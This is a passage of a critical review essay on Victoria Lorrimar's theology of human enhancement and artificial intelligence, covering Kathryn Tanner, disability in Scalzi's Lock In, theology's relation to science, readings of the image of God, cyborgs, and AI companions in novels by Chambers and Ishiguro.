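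Burdett and Lorrimar find more to agree with in critical posthumanism, which rejects the idea that humans are separate from and superior to animals, machines and nature. Donna Haraway, its best-known writer, says that humans become what they are only together with other species and with their tools. Burdett and Lorrimar like the emphasis on relationship and on humans' capacity to change, but they object that Haraway and her colleagues can't say what the change is for.

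The phrase "creatures bound for glory" joins their two aims. They explain it using the German theologian Jürgen Moltmann's distinction between a future that grows out of the present and a future that arrives from God. Technology can improve the first kind, as medicine plainly has. Only God can bring about the second, in which Christians place their final hope. Enhancements are therefore "neither categorically prohibited nor imperative", and people have to judge them as they would any other technology. In the 2025 book, Lorrimar restates this position and says that people should judge enhancements case by case.

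### Kathryn Tanner on changeable human nature

The claim that enhancement isn't forbidden relies heavily on the American theologian Kathryn Tanner, who denies that human nature is fixed. Many objections to enhancement assume that it is, and that technology could damage it. Tanner argues that humans become the image of God only when Christ remakes them. They couldn't be remade so thoroughly if their nature set rigid limits, so God must have created them changeable. She thinks genetics also supports this view.

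The ethicist Gerald McKenny called Tanner's view a "transhumanist theology" because she seemed to value people only for what they might become. Burdett and Lorrimar take the criticism seriously but think McKenny overlooks that, for Tanner, openness to God is itself a gift people already have, so they have worth now. In her view, sin stops people from flourishing, not a fault in how God made them.

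The argument has a larger gap. Tanner writes about what God does to human beings, and it doesn't follow that they may do the same to themselves with drugs or implants. Lorrimar admits something close to this when she discusses the early theologians behind Tanner's view, such as Irenaeus and Gregory of Nyssa. The growth they had in mind was mostly moral and spiritual, and they could not have imagined biotechnology.

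So Tanner's account removes an objection to enhancement but doesn't show that it is permissible. Lorrimar's case for permitting it relies on her 2022 book's view of technology as a proper use of God-given creativity. She told Eternity News that humans are "very junior partners" in God's work and should approach these technologies with discernment instead of avoiding them. She also holds that nobody is obliged to enhance themselves, because if God brings people to glory by grace, they don't need an implant to get there.

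### Disability, cure and access

The 2025 book offers two things to look for when judging case by case, and Lorrimar approaches both through John Scalzi's novel *Lock In* (2014). A virus has left a significant share of the world's people fully paralysed. Brain implants let these "Hadens", named after the syndrome, meet in a virtual world and operate robot bodies in the physical one. Twenty years on, the robots work so well that some politicians no longer count Hadens as disabled and want to cut their support. Other people are developing a cure, which some Hadens don't want. One of them objects, "You say 'cure.' I hear 'you're not human enough'." Scalzi compares these Hadens with deaf people who refuse cochlear implants because they regard deafness as part of their culture.

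Lorrimar uses the disability scholar Lennard Davis's distinction between impairment and disability. An impairment is a physical fact, such as a missing leg, while a disability is what society makes of it by putting up barriers. If a flight of stairs disables a woman who can't walk, doctors can try to change her legs, or builders can put in a ramp. Lorrimar asks why people so often think of the legs first. She notes that even Scalzi's robots stand upright on two feet, and that Chris, the rich Haden who narrates the book, buys an expensive replacement robot to avoid being seen in a wheelchair.

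This position unexpectedly matches Sandel's complaint that enhancement changes human nature to fit the world when people should be changing the world. One can accept that complaint without believing, as the secular humanists do, that human nature should stay as it is.

But a ramp does nothing for chronic pain, or for a disease that gets worse every year. Lorrimar goes further than her own case-by-case method allows when she writes that to see technology as cure is "a failure of imagination". She notes elsewhere that disabled people disagree about cures, and some of them want one very much. Her method ought to leave room for them.

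Disability also raises a difficulty about resurrection. Early theologians such as Augustine expected God to remove every impairment from the risen body. Nancy Eiesland, whose book *The Disabled God* (1994) did much to establish disability theology, rejected this view because she thought it erased disabled people's bodies. She and later writers point to the risen Jesus, who still had the marks of the nails. Lorrimar reports the debate without settling it. The Gospel stories probably support a middle view, in which a risen body keeps the marks of a person's life but not necessarily their impairments. The nail marks are still there for Thomas to touch, but they don't seem to stop Jesus from walking or sharing a meal.

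It also matters who can pay. In Scalzi's sequel, *Head On*, private companies take over the services Hadens rely on, and the poorer ones lose out. Lorrimar sides with the theologian Elaine Graham, who expects enhancement to widen the gap between rich and poor and suspects that cheap labour in poor countries will help pay for the upgrades of the rich. Some supporters of enhancement argue instead that a few cleverer people would solve problems for everybody. Nobody can test either forecast yet, but Graham's is closer to how expensive technologies have usually spread. Her forecast also complicates the idea of a "case", because a memory implant might do its first buyer no harm and still be a bad thing to sell if employers came to expect one and most applicants couldn't afford it.

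## Science fiction, artificial intelligence and the image of God

Lorrimar treats novels such as *Lock In* and *Glasshouse* as serious material for theology. This approach needs some defence because the novels' events are invented. She began to defend it in a paper for a 2019 conference panel on the theologian Joshua Reeves's book *Against Methodology in Science and Religion*, and published the paper in 2020.

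### Why theology shouldn't borrow credibility from science

Reeves was criticising scholars who try to make theology respectable by showing that it works like a science. Of the three he discussed, Nancey Murphy appealed to scientific method and J. Wentzel van Huyssteen to scientific rationality. Alister McGrath, Lorrimar's doctoral supervisor, appealed to realism, the view that successful theories describe the world as it is. Reeves thought all three wrongly assumed that the sciences have a common essence that theology could share.

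Reeves (2020), in *Methodology in Science and Religion*, explains the mistake with a story. A woman who has lived apart from society since childhood gets advice from someone she can't see. The medicines it recommends work, so she also believes what it tells her about the stars. Then she learns that many people have been sending the messages independently. The good medical advice no longer gives her any reason to trust the astronomy. Reeves thinks that, in the same way, the success of one science is no reason to trust another, and certainly no reason to trust theology. He is not a relativist, and he wrote during the Covid-19 pandemic that medical researchers could say many true things about the virus.

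The story exaggerates how separate the sciences are. Geologists rely on nuclear physics to date rocks, for example, so success in physics gives people some reason to trust geology. But this doesn't help a theologian, whose claims about God don't rest on physics in this way.

Lorrimar (2020), in *Science and Religion*, agrees with Reeves and concentrates on Murphy, who had said that theologians would succeed by showing theology to be "in the same ballpark" as science. Lorrimar thinks they would do better to examine science itself more closely. Scientists also start from assumptions they didn't reach by reason alone, and their metaphors affect what they see. She takes an example from the philosopher Mary Midgley. Biologists chose the words "transcription" and "translation" for the steps that lead from DNA to protein, which encouraged people to think of genes as digital information that controls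 everything else.

She also mentions famous discoveries, such as the chemist August Kekulé finding the structure of benzene through a dream of a snake eating its own tail. Reeves replied that philosophers of science had always accepted imagination in discovery and had excluded it only from the justification of theories. Kekulé's dream is therefore weak evidence for Lorrimar, because chemists had other grounds for accepting his structure. Midgley's example is better because the metaphor affects how biologists interpret what they have already found. Reeves himself accepts that people need imagination to make sense of scientific data.

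He had suggested three ways forward for science and religion. Scholars could work on particular problems in particular sciences, which he considers the future of the field, or keep debating method without assuming that science has an essence. They could also act as "historians of the present", describing how people now use the categories of science and religion and questioning what they take for granted. According to Lorrimar, he found this last proposal the least viable, but she liked it and wanted to count novelists among the historians. She thought Philip Pullman's fantasy novel *The Secret Commonwealth* "would likely do better than many academic publications" at starting a conversation about science and religion, although Pullman is an atheist. Reeves welcomed "imaginative renderings of the larger world picture", but he expected scholars with training in both fields to provide them.

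### Fiction as a meeting ground

In the 2025 book, Lorrimar presents science fiction as a place where theologians and scientists can meet because it belongs to neither of them. She adopts the writer Judith Merril's description of the genre, in which an author takes the known facts, changes something, and works out how people would respond. Characters can state a view bluntly, or even exaggerate it, without annoying readers who disagree, because readers don't usually take a character's opinions as claims about the real world.

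Artificial intelligence suits this approach because the people who make predictions about it draw on fiction, so reading that fiction can help a theologian understand what some technologists hope for. The novelist Vernor Vinge introduced the term "Singularity" for a future in which intelligence has grown beyond what people can now predict. Futurists adopted the term, and Ray Kurzweil predicted that the Singularity would arrive in 2045. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, uses "apocalyptic AI" to mean the hope that people will soon build supremely intelligent machines and live forever inside computers. He argues that this hope borrows from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief, including the expectation of a transcendent new world and purified bodies. He also thinks it helps researchers win public attention and funding.

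Zoë Lehmann Imfeld (2021), in *Have We Forgotten How to Have Fun in Literature and Science?*, objects to this sort of arrangement. A literary scholar who spent two years among astronomers and astrophysicists at the University of Bern, she complains that other disciplines expect literary studies to be "in service" to them. Gurr and Kluwick (2021), in *Literature and …?*, which introduces the journal issue containing her article, summarise her concern that researchers often use literary texts only for how they represent the world, and that in many cases literary scholars don't get to use their main skills. She discusses two short stories about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which quantum theory seems to leave a cat both alive and dead. Asking only whether the stories got the physics right would miss most of what makes them stories.

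Lorrimar concedes much of this. She agrees that ideas change when a novelist uses them, and that people should read science fiction as literature and not as a source of instructions. This is partly why she avoids explicitly Christian science fiction, where readers are tempted to treat every detail as doctrine. She doesn't think anyone should read J. R. R. Tolkien's creation story, the "Ainulindalë", as his definitive theology of creation. She also insists that reading fiction is worthwhile for pleasure alone.

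Lorrimar pays uneven attention to how novels are written. On *Lock In*, she points out that John Scalzi never reveals the gender of his narrator, Chris, and that many readers don't notice. There are two audiobooks, one read by a man and one by a woman. Her point about the narrator shows the kind of attention Lehmann Imfeld wants, because the effect depends on how Scalzi wrote the book. But Lorrimar uses Charles Stross's *Merchant Princes* novels, about families who can walk between parallel worlds, mainly as a case study in how technology passes from richer societies to poorer ones, and a plot summary would serve that purpose nearly as well.

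She also mentions a worry from the French philosopher Jacques Ellul but doesn't really answer it. Ellul thought that stories about extreme technology make people complacent about the technology they have. Someone who watches films about killer robots, for example, may find a program that sorts job applications harmless by comparison.

### Three readings of the image of God

Theologians writing about AI often turn to the *imago Dei*. Lorrimar divides interpretations of it into three kinds. Substantive readings identify the image with something humans have, traditionally the ability to reason. Functional readings identify it with a role humans perform, such as caring for the rest of creation, and relational readings identify it with their relationships with God and one another. Substantive readings dominated for most of Christian history, but many theologians now prefer one of the other two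 kinds.

AI raises a different problem for each interpretation of the image of God. If the image is reason, a machine that reasons well seems to rival humans. If it is a role, people might hand some of the work to machines, though a theologian could reply that God gave the responsibility to humans. If it is a relationship with God, nothing an engineer builds or measures will settle whether a machine bears it.

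Lorrimar doesn't choose between them, because she doesn't think theologians should rely too heavily on the doctrine. The Bible refers to the image of God in only a few places, and interpreters have never agreed about what it means. The theologian Jeanine Thweatt-Bates calls it "stubbornly mysterious". People have also used the doctrine to justify social hierarchies and to exclude those who seemed to lack the right characteristic. If the image is reason, for instance, someone with a profound cognitive disability appears to have less of it. Lorrimar sees the same danger in definitions of personhood. She seems right, since a definition strict enough to exclude machines will probably exclude some people too.

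The doctrine has also affected other animals. The historian Lynn White argued in 1967 that Christians had used it to set humans apart from nature and treat nature as a means to human ends, with disastrous ecological results. Lorrimar finds the theologian David Clough's position more careful. Clough accepts that people are bound to be most interested in God's dealings with humans, which are the ones they know about, but he denies that God made everything else for humans' sake.

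She also recommends "deep incarnation", the idea that when God became flesh in Jesus, God joined all living things and not only humanity. This gives Christians a strong reason to value animals. The idea is much less useful for thinking about AI, because "flesh" here means biological life.

### Cyborgs in Eden

When discussing machines, Lorrimar relies more on critical posthumanism, especially Donna Haraway's figure of the cyborg. A cyborg is part organism and part machine, so it doesn't fit neatly into pairs such as nature and culture, or human and animal. Haraway thinks people don't either, since every human body depends on vast numbers of microbes, for example. N. Katherine Hayles, another posthumanist, argues that technology has always been part of what humans are.

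Thweatt-Bates applies this to Genesis and describes Adam and Eve as cyborgs, although she knows Haraway said a cyborg "would not recognise" the Garden of Eden. She means that the first humans are both like and unlike God, the animals and each other, and that these relationships make humans unique without giving them a higher rank. Lorrimar finds this useful because it lets Christians keep some idea of human distinctiveness without claiming that humans are in charge.

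Lorrimar is less critical of an argument she takes from Hayles, that AI can't "usurp" human rights because rights and conscious agency never belonged only to humans. But two parties with rights can still conflict, and a translator who loses her job to a program has a complaint whether or not the program has rights.

### Persons, tools and companions

Noreen Herzfeld, who also criticised mind uploading, thinks people should regard AI systems as tools. Lorrimar reports that Herzfeld starts from the Jewish philosopher Martin Buber's distinction between meeting another person as a "Thou" and dealing with an object as an "It". Herzfeld adds criteria from the Protestant theologian Karl Barth, who thought that a real encounter involves looking each other in the eye, speaking and listening, helping each other, and doing so gladly. She concludes that nobody can have an I-Thou relationship with an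 AI.

Scott Midson, a theologian who has written a book on cyborgs, rejects Buber's framework. He wants to put "We" beside "Thou", because he thinks humans and chatbots are both made up of relationships, including relationships with other humans and chatbots. A chatbot's answers come from the writing of many people, and someone who talks to it every day may pick up some of its phrases. This view describes well how people and programs influence each other, but it doesn't tell anyone how to treat a chatbot, since books and houses also influence people and nobody owes them kindness.

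Lorrimar doesn't fully side with either. She warns that people readily see human qualities in machines that don't have them, and she thinks the use of robots as companions for the elderly should make societies examine their priorities. But she asks whether a relationship that isn't I-Thou must be worthless. She mentions early studies in which AI helped deliver cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic pain, and she imagines children having a personal tutor they regard with warmth. She draws on Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, a novel narrated by a sick girl's android companion, to suggest that AI might add to human relationships without replacing them.

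This is a sensible middle position, because people form many kinds of attachment, and few meet Barth's standard. Its weak point is the word "supplement". A lonely man may start talking to a chatbot between visits from his daughter, and she may visit less once she knows he has company. Whether AI supplements or replaces people depends on what families, care homes and companies do with it, so looking only at a person's relationship with the AI can't settle the question.

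Theologians have long taught that God "accommodates" revelation to human minds, putting it in a form they can grasp. Lorrimar wonders whether something similar could happen between humans and AI, or even between AI and God, though she admits this is conjecture.

### Dex and Mosscap

Becky Chambers's *Monk and Robot* novellas make the best case for valuing an AI without pretending it is human. They are set on a moon called Panga, where robots became conscious long ago, rejected the work they had been built for and went to live in the wilderness. The humans let them go. Dex, a travelling monk who serves tea to troubled people, meets a robot called Mosscap, which has come to find out what humans need.

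Mosscap calls itself "it", and Dex protests that Mosscap is more than an object. Mosscap is slightly offended and replies that it would never call Dex just an animal. "We don't have to fall into the same category to be of equal value," it says.

Dex means to be generous, but assumes that respecting Mosscap means counting it as human. Lorrimar thinks many theologians do the same when they ask whether an AI could be a person, because they make its standing depend on how closely it resembles humans. In another Chambers novel, a ship's AI called Lovelace complains about humans who think every AI wants a body. Lovelace calls this "such an incredibly organic bias", although she thinks she would quite like a body herself.

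Mosscap's reply shows that two beings can differ in kind and matter equally, but not that any actual AI matters. Chambers tells her readers that the robots are conscious, and Ishiguro lets his readers hear Klara's thoughts. No one has that sort of access to a chatbot. If a chatbot has no experiences, that lack, rather than its difference from humans, is the reason for treating it as a tool. Lorrimar recognises that imagining AI with human qualities doesn't give it those qualities, but she doesn't offer another way to tell which machines are conscious like Mosscap.

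### Old and new kinds of AI

Lorrimar's decision to set technical feasibility aside causes problems here and in her account of what AI is. She writes that AI's proponents believe human intelligence "is reducible to formal logic and a set of symbols". That was a fair description of many early programs, in which people wrote the rules. A medical program might contain a rule that a patient with a fever and a stiff neck should be checked for meningitis.

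Developers train today's language models on an enormous amount of text instead of writing down rules for using English. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model is good at predicting what comes next. Someone can build such a system without believing that human thought is a kind of logic. Lorrimar knows about this training, and in the same chapter she says that language models rely "secondhand" on the experience of people with bodies.

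Her argument that embodied cognition counts against AI works well for a program that manipulates symbols by fixed rules and has no connection to anyone's experience. It is weaker for a model that has learned from millions of sentences by people who know what warmth feels like, though the model may still not understand them. Lorrimar cites the theologian Andrew Davison, who suggests that words such as "learning" apply to humans and machines by analogy, in related but different senses, and leaves open how far machine understanding could go.

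She also notes that companies selling AI companions often charge more for voice than for text, which she takes as a sign that a more bodily presence matters to people. She may be right, but the higher price could also reflect the cost of providing voice.

Her hopes for AI companions and tutors depend on how AI works, but her doubts about the *imago Dei* and Mosscap's point about equal value don't. In 2025 she described machine learning as "very much in its infancy", which was already doubtful. Schools now use AI tutors and many people talk to chatbots for company, so researchers can study the effects directly. Her newer projects, which gather people's accounts of how they use AI, are better suited to this than a novel is.

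### Awe, anxiety and hidden work

Lorrimar's essay *Going Beyond the Anxiety-Awe Spectrum by Putting the Human Back into Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in the journal *American Religion*, discusses how reactions to ChatGPT and similar systems swung between anxiety and awe. In the 2025 book, she says that both kinds of hype have distracted people from the "human labour and exploitation" involved in making generative AI.

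She gives no examples there, but writers and photographers produced much of the material that the models learn from. Other people label images, rate answers and screen out violent or abusive content, often for low pay. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a mind that appeared from nowhere, whether wonderful or terrible, is unlikely to ask who did this work or what they earned. The argument applies particularly well to models that learn from data, since they need far more human material than the old rule-based programs did.

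It is less successful as a reply to anxiety about AI, which may draw attention away from badly paid workers and still be justified. Lorrimar doesn't say otherwise. She notes that effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, have disagreed since 2022 about existential risk from AI, the risk that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. She doesn't take a side in the book. Doing so would have been difficult without discussing what AI systems can do or may soon be able to do.

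Lorrimar ends the book with Haraway's phrase "staying with the trouble", which means repairing a damaged world bit by bit instead of waiting for it to end or for someone to rescue it. Haraway distrusts talk of salvation because it encourages this waiting. Lorrimar thinks Christians can accept the advice and keep their hope, because they expect God to renew the present creation and so have reason to look after it. She admits that a good story won't repair the world, and that most theologians don't build technologies or write laws. She hopes their ideas will reach the people who minister to, teach and care for others through textbooks and sermons.
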